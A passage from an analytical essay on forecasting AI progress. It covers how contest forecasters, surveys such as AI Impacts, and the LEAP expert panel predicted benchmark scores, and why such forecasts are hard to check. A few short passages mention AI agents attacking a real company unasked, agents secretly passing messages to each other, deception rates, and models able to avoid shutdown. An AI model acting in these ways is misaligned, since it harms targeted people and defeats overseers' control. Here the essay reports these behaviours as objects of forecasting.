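Steinhardt also thought that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the contest's forecasters, though he acknowledged that there were no preregistered predictions to check this against. His evidence included the surprise he had publicly expressed in 2021 at the forecast for 2025, and a remark from at least one person who told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. There is a dated record of his surprise, but he recounted the remark from memory after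 a model had solved half the problems, and Fischhoff and Beyth's students show how much such recollections can shift.

### Whether the forecasters had an excuse

Low pay is one possible reason for the forecasters' errors. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was only about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per question, so people may not have tried very hard.

Hypermind's interface also capped how wide a distribution participants could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own entries, later considered how much this had affected him. On MATH, he hadn't used all the width he was allowed. He thought a more flexible tool would probably have led him to put more weight on high scores, but he was 90 percent confident that the actual score of 50.3 percent would still have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU, he thought there was perhaps a 40 percent chance that removing the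 cap would have brought the result inside his interval. He made these guesses knowing the results, but he had also complained about the low maximum in his notes on the MMLU forecast. The cap may therefore explain some of the MMLU miss, but it explains very little of the MATH one.

Google published Minerva's score on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed, apparently by coincidence. If it had come out a day later, the record would have been about 7 percent and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. The 2022 figure alone is therefore a weak basis for conclusions. But the timing doesn't explain why the forecasters had also predicted only 21 percent for June 2023, when the result was 69.6 percent.

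Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and an interest in AI, for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety used a tool that allowed distributions of any shape. The group gave AI roughly a one in four chance of scoring above 50.3 percent by 2026, but AI had reached that score by 2022. Low pay and a bad interface can't explain this second miss, and lack of skill is not a very plausible explanation either.

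One reader argued that forecasters could have done better without foreseeing anything like Minerva. Scores on a new benchmark can jump when few people have tried it. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3 percent in the original paper to 49 percent within a year. The reader therefore thought a forecaster in 2021 should have used a much wider distribution for MATH. The reader conceded that this argument was made in hindsight, but it relied on information available at the time.

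### The 2023 round

Steinhardt then decided to make forecasts of his own. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) records them with the reasoning behind them, which came out of a one-hour exercise with his research group. For MATH, they looked at the question from several angles:

- The record had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, which would give 85 percent by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first jump, so Steinhardt assumed 60 percent of that speed and got 71 percent.
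- He listed ways to improve on Minerva, such as choosing better among a model's many attempted answers. If a large organization made a serious attempt, he expected a gain of about 21 points, which again gives 71 percent.
- There had been about 1.7 leading language-model papers a year. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next year is e^(−1.7), or 18 percent. Allowing for work aimed specifically at mathematics, he put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at 12 percent.

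He combined these into a median of 71 percent and then raised it to 73, partly because the Metaculus crowd's forecast was 74. His median for MMLU was 82 percent. Hypermind's forecasters predicted much lower scores, 64.1 percent for MATH and 72.5 percent for MMLU. Steinhardt wrote at the time that the MMLU forecast looked too low, since combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74 percent.

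The results in June 2023 were 69.6 percent for MATH and 86.4 percent for MMLU. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that they fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The MATH result was within Hypermind's distribution, but the MMLU result was again far outside it, even though Hypermind's forecasters had another month to update and could have read his criticism.

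Two outcomes near the middle of a forecaster's distributions are encouraging but prove little. With well-calibrated distributions, both outcomes fall in the middle half 25% of the time, and with needlessly wide distributions this happens more often.

Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. Most of the improvements he listed did happen. But he had forgotten that future models would train on more data as well as be larger, and that a new system can be worse than the old one in some respects. He guessed that about 8 points of the gain on MATH came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, whereas he had mostly been thinking of better ways to prompt it. Checking the reasons is a better test of foresight than checking the score alone, because a forecast can also be accurate when its errors cancel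 out.

The result depended on the rules. The paper that set the MATH record also described a method that scored about 10 points higher but used training data that the rules excluded. Counting that method would have put the result close to 80 percent, above Steinhardt's median instead of below it. After the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3 percent, and readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether such a result would count. One reader, who had helped collect human scores on MATH, said the question had never allowed calculators and pointed to a comment from early 2022. Another couldn't find this rule in the Metaculus question. Steinhardt had listed calculators among the possible improvements, so his forecast apparently assumed that models could use them. He also judged ambiguous cases, an arrangement he had called "perhaps a bit sketchy".

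In another comment, a participant in two of the contests said they had stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Someone replied that prediction markets should encourage trading on inside information because it makes them more accurate. That may be true, but a forecast by someone who has already seen the result isn't evidence of foresight, and readers can't tell from its timestamp that the forecaster had seen it.

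Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd slightly ahead of himself based on its July 2022 forecast, but the ranking depends on which date's forecast is used. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* displays a median of 76.3 percent for June 2023, with half the probability between 70.7 and 79.5 percent. The actual result was just below that range.

A crowd's final forecast can also be mistaken for an early one. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) opened in December 2021 and asked about the record at the start of 2025. It shows a crowd median of 95 percent beside a result of 94.8 percent, but forecasters could update their predictions until the day the question resolved. In 2021, Hypermind's participants predicted 52 percent for June 2025.

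### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts of an IMO gold medal were scored in the previous section, also included questions about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred. For a benchmark score, this is presumably the probability of a score at least that high.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
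|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, the superforecasters by much more. The experts gave one outcome a 43.5 percent chance, so it was no surprise, and the other two outcomes were only mild surprises given their forecasts.

In the first of the tournament's two stages, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55 percent. Steinhardt points out that Minerva appeared around the time these forecasts were due, and that the experts may have heard of it sooner, which could explain some of their lead. By the second stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts, but they were still too low. At least one participant was by then citing the Hypermind miss as a warning against underestimating progress.

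Experts may also just be more optimistic about technology. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32, but the actual figure was 0.01. The climate experts were not the same people as the AI experts, but in both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, which is roughly what one would see if they had no special insight into either.

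Individual participants failed to beat simple algorithms across the 38 resolved questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals. There was weak evidence that the median beat the assumption of no change, but none that it beat extrapolating the trend. Anyone who claims that "forecasters" foresaw something should therefore specify whether they mean individuals or the crowd's median.

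Forecasters have not always been too cautious about AI. An analysis of Metaculus questions by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Anyone who had corrected for this apparent bias would have done worse at forecasting MATH scores a year later.

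The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether people who were accurate about the near future held different views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A consistent difference would have been a reason to give the accurate forecasters' view more weight, but the correlations were close to zero and none were statistically significant. With only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, accuracy is hard to measure precisely, so a modest correlation could have gone undetected. For now, a good record on benchmark scores is little reason to trust someone's view of long-run risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

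### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest ran a survey of predictions for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the answers of its 421 participants, most of whom came from AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would end extremely badly. If superforecasters were too skeptical of rapid progress, these participants could be expected to predict too much of it.

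| Benchmark | What it tests | Record at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software engineering problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
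| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Participants did well overall. The median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, and only the one for Cybench was off by as much as 20 points. On each benchmark, between 70 and 87 percent of the participants who also gave 80 percent intervals captured the result. This was much better than Hypermind's first round.

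The FrontierMath match is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the reported record from 2 to about 24 percent. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 percent below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10 percent above it afterward. AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that 138 ranked participants answered before the announcement and 275 after. The overall median was near 40.7 partly because the early and late errors offset each other, and a different mix of early and late answers would have moved it.

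Other forecasts of FrontierMath scores were far too high. An early crowd of 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) had a median of 65.7 percent and a lower quartile of 52 percent. In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst also expected the score to clearly pass 50 percent, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level and it seemed reasonable that models would soon solve most of those. The analyst later thought these levels were a poor guide to which problems are hard for models, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

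The RE-Bench match depends on which models someone happened to test. The final score is Gemini 3 Pro's and covers five of the seven problems. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. Some participants predicted scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum, which suggests they hadn't thought much about the scale.

On Cybench, some participants expected the benchmark to be hard, without extrapolating from earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. This second group was predicting company behavior and may have had no particular opinion on what the models could do.

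The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, and the baseline may be part of the reason. Many forecasters started from o3's reported score of 71.7 percent. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, a review written partway through the year, explains that the organizers didn't count this score because it was the best of five attempts, and they accepted only single attempts. By their rule, the record in December 2024 was 62 percent, so anyone who extrapolated from 71.7 started almost 10 points too high.

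### Questions about risk in the same survey

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median probability was 60 percent for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65 percent for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30 percent for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

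The crowd's surprise on the three questions adds up to 3.1 bits by the formula from the previous section, compared with 3.0 bits for answering 50 percent each time. So the crowd that did well on benchmark scores did no better than chance on these questions, although three questions are far too few to judge much about its skill.

Epoch AI concludes that participants underestimated the biological and chemical risk. A forecast of 30 percent isn't enough to establish this, because things with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often. The participants' written explanations are better evidence. A model could reach the high level either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many participants argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they didn't expect the second either, and GPT-5.2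 seems to have met that condition.

These questions were about what help a model could give and what label OpenAI would attach to it, although they sound as if they were about behavior. Even the "model autonomy" category covers what a model is able to do, such as avoid being shut down.

Participants did worst at forecasting revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. Knowing what score a model will get is evidently not enough to predict how much customers will pay for it or how much the public will worry.

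The AI Futures Project suggests that, since the participants were about right on benchmarks and their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, this would "naively" indicate that such AI is on track for 2030. One reason to doubt this inference is that, in the same survey, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were only very slightly less accurate than those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores have to do with human-level AI, and benchmark results won't settle that disagreement.

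### The 2026 round and FrontierMath today

The organizers repeated the exercise for 2026 and stopped taking forecasts on January 25. The questions again covered benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion, and the results are due when the year ends. This time the rules on awkward cases are fairly detailed. *What will be the best FrontierMath*, a market on the 2026 question, counts only single attempts, lets the organizers adjust or disqualify a score if a model has seen the problems in training, and gives Lifland the final say.

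In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The best Tier 4 score in July 2025 was about 5 percent. On Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI*, traders gave about a 99 percent chance that AI would reach 80 percent in 2026 on Tier 4 and also on the three easier tiers.

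An accurate median forecast for December 2025 does not show that the same people foresaw progress in 2026. Checking that requires their forecasts for 2026. One forecast from early in the year has already proved too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a prediction of how long the software tasks, measured in human working time, would be that the best model could complete with about 50% success by the end of 2026. The record when the prediction was made was about five hours. Earlier trends pointed to a little under 20 hours, and the forecaster chose a median of 24 to allow for faster progress. A month later, the forecaster judged that this was too low.

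High scores also make a benchmark less useful for forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that scores on leading benchmarks often reach the ceiling within two years. After that, bold and cautious forecasters will both predict scores in the high nineties, so the result can't distinguish between them.

### When the benchmark changes

To compare a forecast with a result, the two have to be about the same quantity. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a preprint with a single author, describes what goes into a score. In slightly simplified form,

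score = h(θ; v, p, r, j) + error,

where θ is the model's underlying ability, v the version of the benchmark, p the prompting method and any software around the model, r the computing resources it may use, and j the judge or scoring procedure. A forecaster usually has θ in mind, but the score can move when any of the others changes.

OSWorld is an example of a change in v. A major update in July 2025, halfway through the year the survey covered, changed most of its tasks, and its maintainers have since updated about 10 percent of the instructions. Another 10 percent of the tasks use live data from the web. A forecaster who predicted 60 percent at the start of the year was predicting the score on a somewhat different test from the one models took in December. The survey's official result also changed from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after Epoch AI published its analysis, and this change increased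 the error of the median forecast from about 6 points to nearly 13.

On FrontierMath, the measured progress depends on who ran the test. The starting figure of about 24 percent came from OpenAI's own evaluation of o3, while the final result came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was 18.7 percent. Progress over the year was therefore about 17 points using the survey's figures, but 22 using Epoch AI's throughout. Scores can also be approximate. The RE-Bench record in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), a progress update from May, was one the organizers had estimated by eye from a graph.

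Costa tested whether scores from an old version of a benchmark can be converted to a new one, using two pairs of versions. METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, revised its test suite from version 1.0 to 1.1. Across seven models with results on both, each doubling on the old scale corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one (95 percent interval 1.02 to 1.39). A forecast of a fourfold increase on the old version would therefore correspond to about a 5.3-fold increase on the new one. Someone who overlooked the revision could conclude that AI had progressed faster than predicted, even if the forecast was exactly right.

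The other pair was MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, with six models scored on both. The conversion between their scores depended on the scale used. On the logit scale, which is common for percentages, a given gain on the old test went with a gain of about the same size on the new one (a slope of 0.98). The slope was 1.31 on a linear scale and 1.98 on a logarithmic one. Six data points are too few to show which scale a checker should use. Costa estimates that reliably detecting even a 10 percent distortion would take 23 to 31 models with scores on both versions. The safest course is to run the old version again on the new models, though this costs money.

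Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73 percent, came from METR's time-horizon program. A flaw in that program's tasks would affect all 52, so a forecaster who turns out right on many of them may have been right only about METR's tasks. Costa chose the 62 AI systems in his collection largely for an analysis that needed METR's data, so the percentage doesn't estimate METR's share of all published AI evaluations. His conversion slopes are also rough, because his method treats the older scores as free of error. Forecasts should specify the benchmark version, the tools and the computing budget. That recommendation doesn't depend on his estimates, because the disputes over calculators and best-of-five scores already support it.

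### What a score forecast leaves out

Even with a stable benchmark and an honest record, a score forecast covers only how well a system does a task it is given. The Cybench question was about as close to the Hugging Face attack as a score forecast could be. Someone who predicted 82 percent would have foreseen that agents could solve most of a set of professional hacking exercises, but not necessarily that agents would attack a real company unasked.

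Cotra, whose 2022 warning came up at the start, finished third in the 2025 survey, ahead of more than 400 others. Several months later, she was wrong about how many agents had taken part in the attack and what goals most of them had. These results are consistent because the survey asked about scores, risk levels, revenue and public opinion, and none of its questions required a view on whether separate agents would find a way to cooperate.

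Forecasters in a contest could predict behavior directly, such as how often the best model will deceive its user in a fixed test. Costa's list of things worth measuring includes propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. The question would need even more careful wording than one about a capability score because, as on ExploitGym, the instructions and software around a model can change its behavior enormously. A correct forecast of the deception rate still wouldn't show whether the forecaster had ever thought of agents secretly passing messages to one another.

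## Surveys and standing panels of experts

When people say that "experts" did or didn't foresee something, they are often referring to a survey. Survey organizers choose people for their knowledge of the subject and usually pay them, if at all, for taking part, whereas forecasting contests draw people who enjoy forecasting and pay those who turn out to be right. Many people answer a survey, often only once, and the organizers publish one combined figure per question.

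*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey respondents have little time and may use their answers to express what they would like to happen. A poor forecast may therefore reflect a minute's thought rather than a considered belief. However, surveys reach the specialists a government would consult, so if most of them fail to predict a behavior, nobody can object that the forecasters were amateurs.

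### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the last two surveys and compares them with the first. The summer 2022 survey received answers from 738 researchers who had recently published at two leading conferences. The October 2023 survey received answers from 2,778, across six publication venues. Researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain why the answers changed. Most groups also responded at similar rates, but people with strong views about AI may still have been more likely to reply.

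Each respondent in 2023 got four tasks from a list of 39, which gave about 250 estimates per task. For each task, they gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

where Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to the task being feasible by year t. The headline year is the one in which F(t) reaches 50 percent. People tend to call this the median prediction, but it isn't the answer of the median respondent. If 45 percent of respondents were sure that something would happen within ten years and the rest were sure it would take more than fifty, the headline year would be more than fifty years away.

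Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. In a separate question, they estimated when this would be true of every *occupation*.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in about fifteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. If respondents in 2022 had expected such progress, their dates would already have allowed for it. The jump is therefore some evidence that the field was surprised, even though the forecast event still hasn't happened. It is weaker evidence that individuals changed their minds, because the surveys didn't follow the same people over time.

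Dates for individual tasks moved less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier. Compared with 2016, however, 15 of 18 dates had moved later. The survey method may account for part of this apparent pessimism. The organizers fitted curves called gamma distributions, which cover only times after the survey. They also kept all the 2016 tasks on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved them. If researchers in 2016 expected AI to do a task by 2020 and it did, the 2022 survey could still only produce a date after mid-2022, which would count as a move later.

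### Checking a date for "feasible"

The definition of "feasible" makes it difficult to check each predicted year against the year in which AI first did the task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose to, implement it in less than a year. A demonstration therefore gives only the latest possible date for feasibility. If a lab shows a system doing the task in July 2025, the task was feasible before then, perhaps long before if no lab had tried. A task that no lab has demonstrated may also be feasible.

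This biases the comparison in a known direction. If AI does a task before the predicted year, the forecast was too late by more than the gap between the two dates. A forecast may still have been right even if AI does the task after the predicted year.

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 50 percent chance that, by 2028, AI could build a payment processing website from scratch or fine-tune an open-source language model without help. By the end of 2025, the best score on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems in the AI Digest survey, was above the human expert baseline, so the date for fine-tuning is more likely to prove too late than too early. For 33 of the 39 tasks, the 2023 respondents gave at least a 50 percent chance that AI could do them within ten years. These included folding laundry and writing a new song that listeners couldn't tell from a real one by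 Taylor Swift.

### How the wording moved the dates

AI Impacts asked every question about timing in two ways, each to a random half of the respondents. One half was given probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and estimated how many years it would take for the event to become that likely. The other half was given fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and estimated the probability that the event would happen within each.

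In 2023, the fixed-probability group put the 50 percent date for all tasks 17 years away, in 2040, while the fixed-year group put it 34 years away, in 2057. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so the wording must explain nearly all of the difference. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and nobody knows which version is closer to what researchers believed. The wording does not explain the change since 2022, because even the longer 2023 forecast of 34 years is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

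Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a much bigger difference, about 70 years. This is odd, because an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Yet the respondents as a group gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027, and the same chance for every job only by 2037. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they mention some differences between the questions. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest case first may well have led them to give later dates.

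If machines that can do everything arrived in 2040, one could use the same survey to say that researchers had been off by 7 years or by 76, depending on the wording of the question. Wording also affected the answers about harm, with between 38 and 51 percent of respondents giving at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the version they saw.

### A threshold in virology

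In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute posted *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study in which biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters considered how AI might add to biological risk. One question was when AI would reach a certain threshold on a virology test. Most participants did not expect this until around 2030, but AI reached it in early 2025.

Five years is a large error for a forecast made so close to the event. It still reflects uncertainty rather than ignorance in Stirling's sense, because whoever wrote the question had to think of the threshold. The study came out after AI had crossed the threshold, so a checker needs the dates of the individual answers to establish that the forecasts came first. The error also concerns what AI was able to do rather than how it behaved.

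### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to fix several weaknesses of one-off surveys. The same people answer five or six new questions about once a month for at least three years. The first three rounds included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answered the same questions.

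The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and awards prizes for accuracy using proper scoring rules. Each question comes with resolution criteria and background figures. For most quantities, panelists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which record their uncertainty as well as their best guess. They also explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

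Recruitment was harder to control. Of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists for the four expert groups, 280 (7 percent) completed a survey. Others joined by routes such as recommendations. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14 percent of those invited but 28 percent of those who answered. For staff of top AI labs, the shares were 18 percent and 8 percent. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences and found that the main results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how interesting people find forecasting.

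The background figures given to panelists are also part of the record. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030. The institute had told panelists that the current figure was 2 percent, but a later version of the research behind it pointed to about 4.1 percent. An expert who expected a ninefold increase would have written 18 percent, but might have written 37 percent if given the newer figure. Anyone who grades this forecast in 2031 will have to decide whether the expert was predicting an 18 percent share or a ninefold increase.

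Most of the early questions were about capability, adoption or investment. Questions about behavior would fit better in the later rounds that the institute planned on AI safety and on incidents and harms.

### The panel's FrontierMath forecasts

In its first round, the panel predicted the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The question covered Tiers 1 to 3 and excluded Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems. Panelists learned that the record in April 2025 was 19 percent.

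| End of | Median expert | Middle half of experts' best guesses | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27.3–37.5% | 27% |
| 2027 | 55% | 41.3–70% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 60–90% | 50% |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the record at the end of 2025 as 40.7 percent. If that figure covers the same three tiers, the median expert forecast was almost 10 points too low. The AI Digest participants had answered about half a year earlier with less information, but their median was 40 percent. Some of the difference between the two medians may come from the starting score each group saw, since many AI Digest participants had seen OpenAI's own score for o3, while the panel saw a lower result from Epoch AI's tests.

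The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 now look far too cautious. In September 2026 an AI model solved nearly all the problems in the revised Tier 4, which are harder than any the panel was asked about.

Scoring these forecasts may still be awkward. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the benchmark's maintainers corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and removed 5 more. Under the panel's rules, the institute will pay for a test on the original problems, as they stood in April 2025, if the benchmark is revised. But 128 of those 300 problems had errors. If every error had made the stored answer wrong, a model that solved everything correctly would score only about 57 percent, close to the median forecast for 2027. The true ceiling is probably higher, since a problem can contain an error and still have the right stored answer. Still, a rule meant to keep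 the question stable could make a badly mistaken forecast look accurate. The rules let outside experts settle the question if a test on the original version is impossible.

### Coding problems and the length of tasks

Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the panel predicted scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

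A reader of that report pointed out that the number was based on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved at most one each, but three in total. In the reader's view, GPT-5.2 had therefore added only two problems to what AI could already do. The jump is smaller by that measure, but the forecast was still wrong because it was about the best single model.

The panel's spring 2026 update asked for forecasts of METR's measure of how long a software task models can complete with 80 percent success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That put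 the record within 10 percent of the experts' median forecast more than seven months before the end of the year. The survey closed on May 11, so anyone who answered in the last few days could have seen the result.

The experts' median answers also imply an oddly sudden slowdown. They expected an increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, about 1.2 doublings, within about eight months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours also takes about 1.2 doublings, but their median date for 8 hours was 2030, at least three years after they expected 3.4 hours. Medians from two questions need not describe any one person's view, so perhaps few experts expected this slowdown. Superforecasters gave 2028 for 8 hours, and the public gave 2037.

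The same update repeated a question from the first round, nine months earlier, about how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of past technologies. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Because the institute has both answers from each person, it can see who changed their mind, which the AI Impacts surveys can't show. It could also use a panelist's first answer to check a later memory of having "always" expected AI to be important. Individual answers moved in both directions, with 15 percent of participants going up by more than one level and 11 percent going down by more than one.

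### What "23 percent" meant

Panelists read descriptions of three possible worlds at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" one, it is a useful assistant that rarely solves hard problems in new ways. The institute's paper, published on November 10, 2025, reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario and a 28 percent chance of the slow one. This was the panel's most quotable result, but the panelists had actually answered a different question.

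Within days, a reader on an online forum raised objections. The first was that panelists had chosen which scenario would match reality *best*, which is a weaker claim than saying the scenario would come true. One of the paper's authors agreed and promised to add the qualification.

A second, more serious objection was that the numbers were forecasts of a share of people, not probabilities. The question had been "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030, and a forecast that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning. The author at first defended calling the numbers probabilities, arguing that the panel's later verdict stands in for the truth.

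The two quantities can be far apart. Suppose a panelist thinks the rapid scenario has probability p. If it comes about, a share a of the panel will choose it, and if it doesn't, a share b will choose it anyway. The share to expect is

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

With p at 23 percent, a at 90 percent and b at 20 percent, this comes to 36 percent. If 23 percent is instead the answer, p is about 16 percent when a is 90 percent and b is 10 percent, but about 33 percent when a is 60 percent and b is 5 percent. The institute didn't ask for a or b, so nobody can recover p.

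Another critic took up the argument and worked through examples of this kind with the institute's researchers. By early December, the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. The correction fixes the description, but it doesn't establish which question people thought they were answering. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and the institute's own staff had described it in two ways. Copies of the November paper by Murphy and colleagues still contain the phrase "23% chance", so anyone who cites the figure in 2031 should check the question's original wording.

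The researchers chose the odd format because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can still count the panel's votes and reward whoever predicted them well. One of the researchers also said that several pieces of evidence supported each of the paper's five main findings, and the critic acknowledged that the dispute concerned only one question out of 18. That seems fair, since the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies, for example, also rests on forecasts of white-collar employment. But the scenario question was the closest the panel came to asking whether AI would transform the world by 2030, and adding "how likely do you think this is?" beside the version for scoring would have avoided the problem.

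The first critic also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress, since it included household robots that can load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less progress had no lower option to choose. The author replied that "best matching" covers slower futures too, and that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

### What a median hides

A single combined figure can't show whether anyone foresaw the outcome, even if the question was perfectly worded. The 2023 AI Impacts survey gives a 10 percent chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2027. The average would be 10 percent if every respondent had given 10 percent, in which case nobody expected the event, but also if one in ten had been certain of it and the rest had given zero.

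LEAP's data can help distinguish these cases. The total spread of the panel's forecasts has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts.

Across the questions in the first three rounds for which the split could be calculated, 49 percent of the total uncertainty came from individual experts' own uncertainty and 51 percent from disagreement between experts. For example, when asked whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of experts gave a probability of 30 percent or less and another quarter gave 81 percent or more.

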